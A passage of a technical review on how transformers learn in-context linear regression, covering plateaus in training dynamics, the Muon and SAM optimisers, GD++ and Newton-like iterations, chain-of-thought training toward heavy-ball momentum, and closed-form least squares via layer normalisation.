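2. Growth speeds up with size, so one head pulls ahead of the others. Its value, key and query weights rise together and the loss drops.
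3. That head has now removed most of the error it can remove in its direction, so the gradient no longer pushes other heads along it. They are still small, and they go on growing slowly along the remaining directions.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained such a layer from six random starts, with four heads, 31 examples per prompt and variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. All six loss curves had four drops, with plateaus at the heights their formula predicts, which are listed in the table. The times assume that each head starts at 0.01 and is already aligned with its own direction.

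| Directions in use | Variance of the newest | Loss | Approximate time of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 625 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 1,111 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 10,000 |

The last plateau takes up three quarters of the time, although the drop that ends it is the smallest. In real runs, plateau lengths vary because they also depend on each head's random starting weights, and the timing of later drops varies most. Even directions with equal variances can produce separate drops, since one head may start larger than another, but with some seeds training skips the plateaus between them.

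This account is only partly proved. Zhang, Singh and colleagues proved that the gradient vanishes at all these functions. To describe how training moves between them, they assumed a simple form for the weights, based on an analysis of early training, and checked the resulting equations against simulations. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's convergence proof does not carry over directly, because here the gradient vanishes at fifteen functions whose loss is above the minimum.

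Theorists still often merge the weights. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes that merging them can markedly change the training path, but uses the merged form anyway. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also merges them and fixes the value matrix, which leaves one trainable factor and therefore no plateau of this kind. Such models can correctly describe the solution that training reaches, but they are little help in predicting how long an ordinary layer takes to reach it.

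### What the layer computes at a plateau

On each plateau, the layer approximately performs principal component regression, which fits a linear function using only the few directions in which the inputs vary most. For example, suppose y = 3x₁ + 5x₂, x₁ varies more than x₂ across the inputs, and the prompt is long. At the query (1, 1), the layer predicts 0 on the first plateau, 3 on the second, and 8 after the last drop.

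The textbook method computes the principal directions from the data at hand, but the layer stores the training distribution's directions in its weights and applies them to every prompt. It computes a preconditioned gradient step with some directions missing. Zhang, Singh and colleagues describe the final algorithm as approximately least squares. This description is accurate for long prompts, but with 31 examples the layer still has a loss of 0.14, whereas exact least squares would have none.

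A run stopped early can therefore look like evidence for a different algorithm. On the third-direction plateau the loss is flat at 0.21, which a researcher could easily mistake for convergence. The usual tests would then reject the hand-built gradient step, because the layer's predictions would not respond to the query along the weakest direction and its key–query product would lack a component there. Principal component regression with three components would match the layer almost perfectly. These results would be correct for the network at that moment, but they would not show that training leads to principal component regression.

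The simplest safeguard is to train for several times longer than the plateau has lasted. Repeating the run from larger starting weights also helps, because it shortens the plateau. However, a layer with too few heads to represent every direction cannot reach the full solution, no matter how long it trains.

### Larger heads remove most of the steps

Heads in real transformers have key and query matrices of higher rank, so one head can handle several directions. Zhang, Singh and colleagues varied this rank using eight-dimensional inputs. Rank-one heads gave eight plateaus, rank-two heads gave four clear ones and rank-four heads gave two. The other plateaus became brief or disappeared.

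The toy calculation explains why. The first direction a head learns requires three small factors to grow. The head's value weight is then already large, so its next direction requires only two, and the wait is logarithmic. A long plateau returns only when every active head is full and a new head has to start from scratch.

A single head with full-size matrices should therefore show one long plateau and then learn the remaining directions in quick succession. This fits the long plateaus von Oswald and colleagues saw with some seeds, although they used Adam and the theory assumes gradient flow. Zhang, Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with softmax layers, where the loss dropped once with merged weights and several times with separate rank-one heads.

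The route also affects which set of equivalent weights training reaches. Gradient flow from small weights keeps the norms of each rank-one head's value, key and query parts equal, and the layer ends with the smallest total squared weight that can compute its function. Each direction has its own head, and any spare heads stay near zero. The merged version computes the same function with different weights, and its heads' key–query matrices all end up as multiples of one another.

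### Muon learns the heads together

Muon is an optimiser that developers have recently adopted for some language models. It splits the gradient of a weight matrix into its singular directions and gives them all the same size, so weak directions move as fast as strong ones. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed a simplified version without momentum on the same rank-one attention layer in *To Use or not to Use Muon*.

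Every head then grows at the same constant speed until it reaches its target. For long prompts, this takes time proportional to λ^(−1/3), and the size of the starting weights no longer matters. With the variances above, the last head takes about 1.6 times as long as the first to finish, compared with 16 times under gradient flow. The layer doesn't pass near any saddle points, so training has no plateau at which the layer could be mistaken for principal component regression.

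Both optimisers end at the same weights in this analysis, but the theorem assumes that there are as many heads as directions and that each head starts aligned with a different direction. Gradient flow produces this alignment by itself, since the strongest direction outgrows the others. Simplified Muon does not, because all directions grow equally fast. From ordinary random weights, the heads might divide the directions differently. In simulations without the alignment assumption, the heads still learned together. Any run that reaches the minimum must compute the same function, however the directions are divided among the heads.

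Dragutinović and colleagues also found tasks in which the optimiser does change the final function. They trained a two-layer softmax transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on steps of −2. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent did nearly as well on the new step as on +2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. Many functions fit the training sequences but give different outputs for steps of −2, so the route training takes can determine which one the network learns. In-context regression with one linear layer has a single best function, so the optimiser can affect only how the weights are arranged.

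### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss before each step, measures the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This discourages solutions where the loss rises steeply nearby. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared SAM with gradient descent on the separate-weight layer.

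To first order in ρ, SAM has the same resting points as gradient descent, provided that its uphill step never cancels the gradient. It does change the speed of training. Early on, a head's value weight v grows at a rate of λ²v² under gradient descent and λ²v(v − 1.15ρ) under SAM. By this formula, SAM slows the learning of every feature, although Gangavarapu and colleagues write in their introduction that it speeds up the more complex ones. A value weight that starts below 1.15ρ would shrink, so their theorem requires ρ to be small enough to prevent this.

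SAM provably makes the learning times more even. Judging by the formulas, the effect seems tiny when weights start small. For example, suppose the starting weights are 0.01, ρ = 0.0043, and early training ends when each head reaches a tenth of its final size. The direction with variance 0.1 then takes 16.5 times as long as the one with variance 0.4 under gradient descent, and 16.3 times as long under SAM. With merged weights, the effect reverses, and SAM escapes the plateau slightly sooner.

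The experiments favour SAM more strongly. Over 25 runs, its drops in loss were more evenly spaced than gradient descent's, and its median test loss was lower. Since the two methods share a minimum, the typical gradient descent run must have ended above it, perhaps because it was still on a late plateau or had fitted peculiarities of a finite training set.

### Changing the data

Gangavarapu and colleagues also used plain gradient descent on upsampled data, which repeats the examples that a network learns late. This too made the drops more even and lowered the median test loss, compared with gradient descent on the original data. Unlike a change of optimiser, upsampling changes the loss, so it can move the minimum.

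Whether the minimum moves depends on which part of the prompt changes. If upsampling doubles the variance of all the inputs in the weakest direction, from 0.1 to 0.2, the layer learns that direction four times as fast. But with long prompts its final step in that direction also falls from 10 to 5, so on the original data it would recover only half of the true coefficient. If the variance doubles only for the queries, and they remain independent of the examples, the layer learns the direction twice as fast. The minimum then stays where it was, because the query covariance cancels out of Zhang, Singh and colleagues' formula for it.

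## Do deeper transformers learn the textbook iteration or a different one?

Deeper linear transformers trained only on the final prediction usually learn an algorithm that is faster than textbook gradient descent. This algorithm, GD++, changes the inputs at every layer as well as taking a gradient step. Transformers learn plain or preconditioned gradient descent when researchers restrict the weights so that the inputs cannot change, or train the network on written-out gradient steps. The convergence proofs cover cases of this kind, while the evidence that training reaches GD++ is experimental.

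### More than K steps from K layers

The single-layer construction stacks directly. Because each layer passes its altered targets on to the next, K layers take K gradient steps.

To see whether training finds this stack, von Oswald and colleagues trained a looped network that applied one layer twice and a network of five layers with separate weights. Both reached a lower loss than the same number of gradient descent steps with tuned step sizes. Early in training, the coefficients that the networks fitted to a prompt agreed well with those from plain gradient descent. Later they agreed much better with those from GD++, so stopping these runs early would again have suggested the wrong algorithm.

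GD++ needs only a small change to the construction:

W_V = [ I  0 ; w₀ᵀ  −1 ]

P = [ −γI  0 ; 0  η/N ]

The value matrix used to delete the inputs and now keeps them. The layer therefore adds −γ Σᵢ xᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ) to every input xⱼ, including the query. If H stands for Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, the change is

xⱼ ← (I − γH) xⱼ.

The targets still receive an ordinary gradient step.

### Why changing the inputs helps

Gradient descent is slow when some eigenvalues of H are much larger than others. A step of size s on the summed squared error multiplies the coefficient error in a direction with eigenvalue λ by 1 − sλ. The largest eigenvalue limits s, so the error in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue hardly shrinks at each step. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, measures how severe this problem is.

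The GD++ transformation turns each eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)². If H has eigenvalues 1 and 0.25 and γ = 0.3, they become 0.49 and about 0.214, and the condition number falls from 4 to about 2.3. Two plain gradient steps of equal size s leave at best 36 per cent of the original error, at s = 1.6, while two GD++ layers with s = 2.35 leave about 20 per cent. The whole gain comes in the second layer, because each layer updates inputs and targets simultaneously and its own gradient step still uses the old inputs. For the same reason, the last layer's change to the inputs doesn't affect the prediction.

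The learned values of γ fit this explanation. In trained looped networks, von Oswald and colleagues found a γ of 0.179 for prompts of 10 examples, 0.099 for 25, 0.056 for 50 and 0.029 for 100. Longer prompts have larger eigenvalues, so they need a smaller γ. Over 10,000 problems with 25 examples, the eigenvalues of H lay between 0.097 and 7.7. With γ = 0.099, the condition number computed from these extremes falls from about 80 to about 16. A slightly larger γ would have reduced it further, but above 0.1 the condition number rises sharply for some prompts.

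### How closely the trained weights match GD++

The looped network's weights match the GD++ construction. After the usual rescaling, its matrix products have the constructed pattern, with equal values along the diagonal of the block that changes the inputs. Averaging the trained and constructed weights gave a network that performed similarly to both. In this case GD++ has only two free parameters, η and γ.

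The evidence is less complete for five separate layers. GD++ then needs its own η and γ in each layer, which makes ten numbers. With these, it reproduced the trained network's predictions and sensitivities almost perfectly. The network's matrix products have 1,210 entries, so a good fit with only ten numbers is unlikely to be an accident. But averaging the weights raised the loss for most seeds. The simple correction does not account for how a change of scale in one layer alters the scale that later layers need. GD++ and the trained network also agreed less well on inputs far from the training range.

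Networks with more than two layers became unstable during training as they approached the performance of gradient descent, so the researchers kept them stable by clipping every token entry to between −10 and 10. They suspect that the best step sizes for these problems are close to those at which gradient descent diverges. Because the deeper networks reached GD++ when trained using Adam with clipped tokens, the result may not carry over to training without clipping.

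### What the proofs cover

Ahn and colleagues analysed the training loss of stacked linear attention with most of the weights fixed at zero. In the simpler version, each layer has a trainable matrix A in its key–query product and cannot change its inputs, so the network can only take gradient steps preconditioned by its A matrices. For two layers, symmetric A matrices, and standard Gaussian inputs and coefficients, they proved that some choice of diagonal matrices attains the global minimum. A network with diagonal A matrices runs gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate.

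Their result for more layers is weaker. It assumes Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ and coefficients with covariance Σ⁻¹, so that every direction contributes equally to y. They proved that some weights in which each A is a multiple of Σ⁻¹ have a gradient arbitrarily close to zero. The same holds when layers may also change their inputs, with each change a multiple of the identity. If Σ is the identity, this second form is GD++.

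These theorems do not show that training reaches such weights. The gradient is zero at saddle points as well as at minima, and the proof considers a path that starts and stays in the special family of weights. Ahn and colleagues found that the loss can have several critical points and did not classify the others.

Their experiments fill part of the gap. They trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional problems with variances from 1 down to 1/16, using a different random Σ in each of five runs. The loss came close to zero and every A approached a multiple of Σ⁻¹. When the layers could also change their inputs, training produced both predicted patterns, and the gradient steps grew from layer to layer. Larger late steps make sense because the GD++ transformation shrinks the inputs and evens out their eigenvalues.

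The preconditioner Σ⁻¹ is fixed, so it can only undo the average spread of the training inputs. The input change depends on H, which the layer computes from the prompt, so it also corrects for random variation in the particular sample.

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, proved that training converges for a looped network on the same Gaussian data when only the matrix A and one vector u can vary. At the global minimum, u is zero and A is close to Σ⁻¹, so L loops carry out L steps of preconditioned gradient descent. When the inputs have identity covariance and u starts at zero, gradient flow brings the loss close to its minimum.

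The loss is very flat near that minimum. In long prompts with identity covariance, one loop with step size a leaves a fraction 1 − a of the error, so L loops leave (1 − a)ᴸ. The loss is proportional to the square of that remaining fraction. With five loops, using a step size of 0.8 instead of 1 raises the loss from zero to only about a ten-millionth of its starting value. A looped network can therefore predict almost perfectly while its weights are still 20 per cent away from their ideal values, and training slows as the weights approach those values.

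In ten dimensions with two loops, the theorem's result about the minimum requires more than 650 million examples in every prompt, and even at that length its bound allows A to be five times Σ⁻¹. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, pointed out a related weakness in the convergence result. For n examples in d dimensions and L loops, it guarantees a final loss of order d^(5/2)·L·4ᴸ/√n, whereas a single gradient step already achieves order d²/n. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed loss for ten dimensions, two loops and 1,000 examples is about 320, while always predicting zero gives a loss of 10.

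Huang and colleagues fixed this with sharper estimates of how the sample covariance varies between prompts. Their version needs only slightly more examples than dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of loops grows like log d. It guarantees a lower loss than any single layer can reach. In both proofs, however, the block that would let a layer change its inputs is held at zero, so the network cannot express GD++. The proofs establish convergence to the textbook iteration in that restricted network, but leave open what gradient flow does when both iterations are available.

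### Is the learned algorithm Newton's method?

A faster textbook method is also available. Newton's iteration for inverting a matrix starts with a rough guess M for H⁻¹ and repeats

M ← 2M − MHM.

Each repetition squares the error I − MH. In the prompt with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), H is 5 and Σxy is 8. Starting from M = 0.1, the iteration gives 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, close to the inverse of H, 0.2. Multiplying the starting value and these three results by 8 gives the coefficients 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.594, which approach the least-squares answer of 1.6. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 also reaches 0.8 after one step, but it only halves its error each time and takes eight steps to reach 1.594.

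Attention can carry out this iteration if every token stores zⱼ = Mxⱼ alongside xⱼ. A linear attention layer with keys xᵢ, values zᵢ and query vector zⱼ computes Σᵢ zᵢ(xᵢ·zⱼ), which equals MHMxⱼ. Subtracting that from 2zⱼ completes one Newton iteration. After the last iteration, another layer approximates the least-squares prediction by computing Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·z_q), where z_q is the query token's stored vector.

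According to Gatmiry and colleagues, Fu and colleagues (2023) observed that transformers can learn to emulate higher-order methods such as Newton's, which converge faster than gradient descent. This is good evidence that the transformers are not using plain gradient descent, but a fast fall in error from layer to layer is not enough to identify the method they do use, because GD++ can converge just as fast.

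The reason is that the GD++ transformation, apart from a change of scale, is itself a Newton-type iteration that makes all the eigenvalues equal. Once they are equal, a single gradient step solves the regression. The inputs shrink at each layer, so γ has to grow by a factor of 2.25 per layer to keep the iteration at full speed. The table shows the effect for the eigenvalues 1 and 0.25, starting with γ = 1/3.

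| Input changes so far | Condition number, γ fixed | Condition number, γ growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.05 |

A looped network has to keep γ fixed, while separate layers can increase it from one layer to the next. This probably explains why, in the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, five separate layers outperformed ten passes through a looped one. Because γ can grow across separate layers, "GD++" and "Newton-like" partly describe the same behaviour. Telling GD++ apart from the inversion method above would require checking whether the network's layers rescale the inputs or store an approximate inverse.

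The training data can move the learned algorithm further from the textbook iteration. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on prompts with different amounts of noise. The best predictor for such data is ridge regression with a penalty that changes from prompt to prompt, so no fixed schedule of steps suits every prompt. They report that the trained networks combined momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, with a rescaling that depends on the noise level. Each layer still amounted to a variant of preconditioned gradient descent.

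### Training on written-out steps

All these networks had to learn their own intermediate steps. In chain-of-thought training, the model instead learns to write out intermediate results before its answer. Huang and colleagues applied this to a task in which the network must output the coefficient vector w itself. A single linear attention layer takes the examples and a starting guess of zero, appends a new guess as an extra token, and repeats the process on the longer sequence.

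Without intermediate steps, the best such layer takes a single gradient step, as in the query task, but when it can write them, the same layer can take one gradient step per token. During training, Huang and colleagues gave it the correct gradient-descent iterates up to some point and asked for the next one. The target was the true w only after the last iterate.

They proved that gradient flow brings the loss of this training close to zero when the number of steps grows like log d and there are somewhat more examples than dimensions. The theorem requires favourable starting weights. In ten dimensions, the two weight matrices have 968 entries, and training has to learn only 200 of them, all in the two blocks that the construction uses. These blocks start symmetric, with shared eigenvectors and the right signs. One other entry stays fixed at −1, and the rest start at zero, which is their value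 in the solution.

The experiment did not rely on these assumptions. Training from random weights with 750 iterations of Adam produced the constructed pattern up to a scale factor α, whose sign depended on the random start. Different values of α give equivalent weights. The network's final error was near zero with 10 written steps and kept falling as the number of steps increased to 40.

However, most of this algorithm comes from the supervision. With 20 written steps, 20 of the 21 terms in the loss compare the output with a gradient-descent iterate, and the trained weights contain the step size that the researchers chose for those iterates. The experiment shows that an attention layer can learn an update rule from examples of it, but not that training on the answers alone would produce gradient descent.

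The layer learned the rule rather than a list of typical values. Huang and colleagues proved that it can continue for more steps than it was trained on, even though each extra step starts from its own slightly wrong output. It also works for inputs with a different covariance, as long as the eigenvalues stay safely between 0 and 2 divided by the step size. The layer has this limit because gradient descent with that step size converges only in that range.

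### Momentum without a momentum teacher

Gradient descent is a poor choice when prompts are short. In a large problem with two examples per dimension, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread from about 0.09 to 2.9 even if the inputs vary equally in all directions. With the best fixed step size, gradient descent needs about 39 steps to reduce the slowest error tenfold. The heavy-ball method needs about 7. It adds a momentum term to each gradient step:

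wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αₜ·(gradient at wₜ) + βₜ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁).

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, showed that a network can learn the heavy-ball method without training on examples of it. In the first stage of training, they used gradient-descent iterates as targets, much as Huang and colleagues had done. In the second, the network generated its own sequence of estimates, and the loss compared each one with the true coefficients.

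The researchers tested problems with 16 dimensions and 32 examples, and with 12 dimensions and 24 examples, having the network write up to 24 steps. After both stages, the network's errors closely followed those of a well-tuned heavy-ball method, whereas after Stage 1 alone they resembled those of gradient descent. The errors also stayed close to those of gradient descent when the researchers removed the positional encodings, the parts of each token that record which step it belongs to. Without these encodings, the layer cannot treat the latest guess differently from older ones or adjust its coefficients from step to step.

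Heavy-ball emerges because it is the best solution to the Stage 2 problem. When the network starts from zero, each guess it produces is a polynomial in the prompt's covariance matrix, applied to the true coefficients, and each new step raises the degree by at most one. Cai and Cao proved that the best polynomial of each degree is exactly a heavy-ball iterate with suitable α and β. The network cannot set the highest coefficient of its polynomial freely, so it lags by one step, and its guess t + 1 approximates heavy-ball iterate t. Stage 2 favours methods that make progress quickly because it requires a good guess at every step, but it does not supply the update rule.

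The convergence theorem applies only when training starts from weights that are zero outside a few chosen blocks, one block is held at zero throughout, and there are at least ten examples per dimension. The match with heavy-ball covers only the second half of the written steps. The number of steps also grows only as the fourth root of log d, so raising the dimension d from 10 to 10¹⁶ would just double it. The experiments broke several of these conditions, including the one on examples per dimension, and still gave the predicted result.

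When Cai and Cao started Stage 2 from random weights, the gradients became infinite or undefined in every setting they tested, and a smaller learning rate only delayed the failure. Stage 2 therefore reached the heavy-ball solution from a network that already ran gradient descent, but not from an ordinary random start. It is unclear exactly what the teacher contributes. Stage 2 may need gradient descent in particular, or it may only need starting weights that keep the written guesses from diverging. Training from other well-behaved starting weights would help to decide between these explanations.

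### A teacher the network cannot copy

A network can also differ from its teacher because its architecture cannot do what the teacher does. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, studied classification, where each y is 1 or −1 and the network must find a direction θ that separates the two classes. They measured the fit with the exponential loss, the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ), where zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ.

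Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient of this loss by the loss itself. The result is

−Σᵢ zᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ),

which is minus a softmax-weighted average of the zᵢ. A single softmax attention head can compute it exactly. For example, if z takes the values 1 and 2 and θ = 1, the softmax weights are 0.731 and 0.269 and the average is 1.269. Dividing the gradient, −0.319, by the loss, 0.252, gives the same number with a minus sign.

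Zhang and Cao trained one softmax layer to reproduce the result of a single step of *ordinary* gradient descent, the teacher. If the weights start at zero, the inputs are Gaussian, and there are at least on the order of d² examples, training provably converges to a layer that takes a normalised step instead. Its step size is close to the teacher's step size α multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ² is the variance of each input coordinate. This factor is roughly the typical loss on the training prompts, so the normalised step approximates the teacher's step well on those prompts.

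The difference between normalised and ordinary gradient descent matters when the layer runs repeatedly. As the fit improves, the loss and its gradient shrink, which slows ordinary gradient descent, but normalisation cancels this effect. Zhang and Cao looped the trained layer and found that it closely followed normalised gradient descent and outperformed ordinary gradient descent, even on input distributions not seen in training. The normalisation came from the softmax, and because the teacher provided only a single step, the iteration came from the researchers' looping of the layer.

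They also trained looped networks with 5, 10 and 20 passes from scratch, using only the true direction as the target. Deeper networks reached a lower loss, and the weights of the 20-pass network had the block pattern of the normalised-gradient construction. This case has no proof, but the training used no teacher, so it gives better evidence than the single-layer result does that training can find the iteration by itself.

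The contrast with Cai and Cao's failed runs may come from the type of attention. A softmax layer adds a weighted average of the zᵢ to its guess, so one pass can't change the guess by more than a fixed multiple of the largest zᵢ. Linear attention has no such limit, and errors in its weights can compound from step to step. Neither paper tested this explanation directly.

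## Does training ever find the closed-form least-squares solution?

Training may sometimes find the closed-form least-squares solution in very small networks that fit a straight line. Hagiwara trained twenty such networks in two experiments, and in four of them the layer normalisation behaved much as it does in a hand-built least-squares construction. But neither experiment tested whether the networks depend on this mechanism, and the test prompts were too similar to rule out an iterative method that gives nearly the same answers. A closed-form construction also exists for regression with several inputs, but it needs more layers than the networks its authors trained had.

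### How layer normalisation divides

The least-squares slope is a quotient, which linear attention cannot compute exactly. Akyürek and colleagues obtained the division from layer normalisation.

To divide y by c, the network first fills a token with the entries

(Kc, y/M, −Kc − y/M, 0),

where K and M are large constants. The entries sum to zero, so normalisation has no mean to subtract. The two entries that contain Kc are far larger than the others, which makes the standard deviation very close to K|c|/√2. Dividing by it turns the second entry into √2·y/(KM|c|), and a weight of KM/√2 in the next matrix then gives y/|c|.

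With K = M = 100, dividing 8 by 5 in this way gives 1.5999. With K = M = 1 it gives 0.70, because the numerator then inflates the standard deviation. The method therefore needs entries of very different sizes. It also loses the sign of c, which doesn't matter when the divisor is a variance.

### Ridge regression with several inputs

With several inputs, the closed form needs the inverse of a whole matrix, XᵀX + λI. Akyürek and colleagues built this inverse one example at a time with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a known inverse A⁻¹ after a new input x:

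(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

The denominator is a single positive number, so each example requires one ordinary division. For the prompt with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), ridge regression with λ = 1 starts from A⁻¹ = 1. The input 1 lowers this to 1/2, and the input 2 lowers it to 1/6. Multiplying by Σxy = 8 gives 1.33, the ridge coefficient found earlier.

Akyürek and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers can carry out one such update. Their appendix breaks the update and the prediction that follows it into fourteen operations, each of which fits in one layer. Each update needs the inverse computed by the previous one, so the number of layers grows with the length of the prompt. The deepest networks they trained had 16 layers and read prompts of 40 examples. That is too few layers to run this construction on a whole prompt, but the networks' predictions still came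 close to least squares.

The construction is also wide, since every token must store d × d matrices. For eight inputs it fills about 235 entries per token, while trained networks with as few as 16 entries per token behaved much like ridge regression, so any closed form that training finds here must be more compact.

### A straight line in two layers

Hagiwara avoided the matrix inverse by fitting a straight line with an intercept. Let x̄ and ȳ be the means of a prompt's x- and y-values, V the variance of its x-values, and C the covariance of x and y. The least-squares prediction at the query u is

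ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄).

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), the means are 1.5 and 2.5, and C and V are both 0.25. The prediction at 3 is therefore 2.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 4. (The earlier answer of 4.8 assumed a line through the origin.)

Once the means are removed, one gradient descent step of size s from zero gives the slope sC, which is the least-squares solution when s = 1/V. Linear attention has to use the same s for every prompt, but layer normalisation lets the network calculate the right step size from each prompt.

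The network has two layers with two heads each, and its tokens have four entries. It normalises the output of each attention layer before adding it to the token. An example enters as (1, x, y) and the query as (1, u, 0). The construction appeared in July 2026. In November, Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, added a mask that leaves the query token out of the attention layers' sums. With N examples and a large constant R, the masked version works as follows:

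1. The input matrix turns each token into (1, x/RN, y/RN, √2 − x/RN − y/RN).
2. The first attention layer adds up the examples and produces N, −x̄/(√2R), −ȳ/(√2R) and a fourth entry that makes the sum zero. The standard deviation is about N/√2, so normalisation gives −x̄/RN and −ȳ/RN in the two middle entries. Adding these to the token subtracts the means, which leaves (x − x̄)/RN and (y − ȳ)/RN.
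3. In the second attention layer, one head writes V and −V into the outer entries. The other writes C(x − x̄)/(√2RN) into the second entry and its negative into the third.
4. V dominates the standard deviation, which is now about V/√2. Normalisation therefore turns the third entry into −(C/V)(x − x̄)/RN, and adding it to the token subtracts the fitted slope from the centred y-value. At the query, where y is 0, the result is the least-squares prediction multiplied by −1/RN.
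5. An output weight of −RN restores the scale and the sign.

The weights in this construction vary widely in size. With N = 50 and R = 50, the input matrix contains entries of 1/2500, the output weight is −2500, and the second layer contains entries of 125,000. Hagiwara remarks that division by layer normalisation forces weights to be either close to zero or extremely large.

The entries need not be quite this extreme. With R = 2, they are 1/100, −100 and 200, and a rough calculation from the formulas puts the construction's average squared error at about 0.00004, already lower than that of the best trained network described below.

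The July version has no mask, so the query token enters the sums as if it were an example with y = 0. This adds roughly (u − x̄)²/N to V and subtracts (u − x̄)ȳ/N from C. Hagiwara assumed that N was large enough to ignore these terms, but with 50 examples they matter. For instance, a query two units from the mean raises a variance of 1 to 1.08. The construction's squared error would average about 0.008 over Hagiwara's test distribution.

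### Twenty training runs

The July experiment is the ten-run test described earlier, and the November experiment has nearly the same set-up. Each prompt had 50 pairs, and the target was the least-squares prediction at the query. Hagiwara drew the intercept, the slope and the inputs from standard normal distributions and added noise with variance 0.04 to the y-values. The ten runs in each experiment differed in both data and starting weights, and Hagiwara kept the weights with the lowest validation error from each run.

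An l1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, applied to the input and output weights in July but only to the output weights in November.

Hagiwara again checked for the constructed mechanism by correlating 1/σ with 1/V over 1,000 new prompts. Here σ is the standard deviation that the second normalisation computes at the query token. The table gives the most informative runs.

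| Experiment | Run | Average squared error | Correlation of 1/σ with 1/V |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, no mask | 1 | 0.00072 | 0.906 |
| | 9 | 0.00105 | 0.926 |
| | 4 (most accurate) | 0.00063 | 0.507 |
| | 8 | 0.00074 | 0.104 |
| November, mask | 1 (most accurate) | 0.000058 | 0.967 |
| | 5 | 0.000109 | 0.989 |
| | 10 | 0.000090 | 0.458 |
| | 6 | 0.000095 | 0.355 |
| | 9 (least accurate) | 0.003176 | 0.224 |

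Masking the query made the construction accurate without assuming a large N, and the trained networks' median error fell from about 0.00099 to 0.00010. Hagiwara changed the penalty at the same time, which may have contributed to the drop in error. The number of runs with a correlation above 0.9 stayed at two, although the number above 0.8 rose from two to four.

In total, 4 of 20 runs passed the 0.9 threshold, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. The networks that passed ranked second and sixth for accuracy in July, and first and sixth in November, so they were not consistently the most accurate.

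Even a high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With 50 standard normal inputs, V lies between about 0.63 and 1.40 in 95 per cent of prompts, and over this narrow range many functions of V are nearly linear functions of one another. For example, a normaliser proportional to √V would be wrong, but its reciprocal would still correlate above 0.99 with 1/V.

### What the selected networks compute

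Hagiwara examined the first run of each experiment more closely. In July, one output weight was much larger than the rest, and it read the third entry of the query token, as in the construction. Hagiwara fitted that entry, z, with the terms of the least-squares formula and obtained

z ≈ 0.003 − 0.002(u − x̄) − 0.244ȳ − 0.225(C/V)(u − x̄).

The correlation between z and this fit was 0.995. In the construction, the last two coefficients are both −1/RN and the others are zero. The trained values are close to this pattern, but they imply an RN of about 4 instead of 2,500. If the network used this mechanism, it used a much less extreme version.

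The entry's correlation with the least-squares prediction itself was −0.994. That leaves 1.2 per cent of the variance unexplained, a squared error of about 0.024 even after ideal rescaling. The whole network's error was only 0.00072, so other parts of the network must have removed about 97 per cent of the remaining error. Hagiwara acknowledges that some further mechanism was at work. All ten July networks were also more accurate than the unmasked construction, whose error would be about 0.008, so none of them can have been an exact copy of it.

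In November's first run, the first entry of each token determined almost the whole output. Hagiwara split the contribution of these entries into the part from the query token and the part from the 50 example tokens. A regression on ten quantities then showed which terms each part supplied. Four of the ten are enough to show the pattern:

| Term | Least squares | Whole output | Query token | Example tokens |
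|---|---|---|---|---|
| ȳ | 1 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.951 |
| (C/V)u | 1 | 1.000 | 1.003 | −0.003 |
| (C/V)x̄ | −1 | −1.003 | −0.243 | −0.758 |
| ȳ/V | 0 | 0.000 | 0.722 | −0.720 |

In the construction, the query token supplies the entire prediction and the readout does not use the example tokens. In the trained network, the query token supplied the part of the prediction that depends on u, while the example tokens corrected the constant part. Unwanted terms such as ȳ/V appeared in both contributions and cancelled.

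The regression explains 99.997 per cent of the variance in the whole output. That figure mostly reflects the network's accuracy, because the unexplained variance is about 0.00005 and the network's test error was 0.000058. Any other method with a similar error would have fitted about as well.

The split between the tokens is also less clear than the coefficients suggest, because ȳ and ȳ/V are nearly equal when V is close to 1. The average of 1/V is about 1.06, so in a typical prompt the query token supplies about 0.046 + 0.722 × 1.06 = 0.81 of ȳ, although its coefficient for ȳ alone is close to zero.

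### Why these prompts cannot tell division from iteration

Hagiwara also compared November's best network with gradient descent on the slope, after subtracting the means. With a tuned learning rate, gradient descent had an error of 0.0426 after one step and 0.000061 after four, compared with 0.000058 for the network. Four gradient steps therefore did almost as well as the network that supposedly computes the closed form.

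The formula for gradient descent explains why. Starting from zero, t steps of size s give the slope

(C/V)[1 − (1 − sV)ᵗ].

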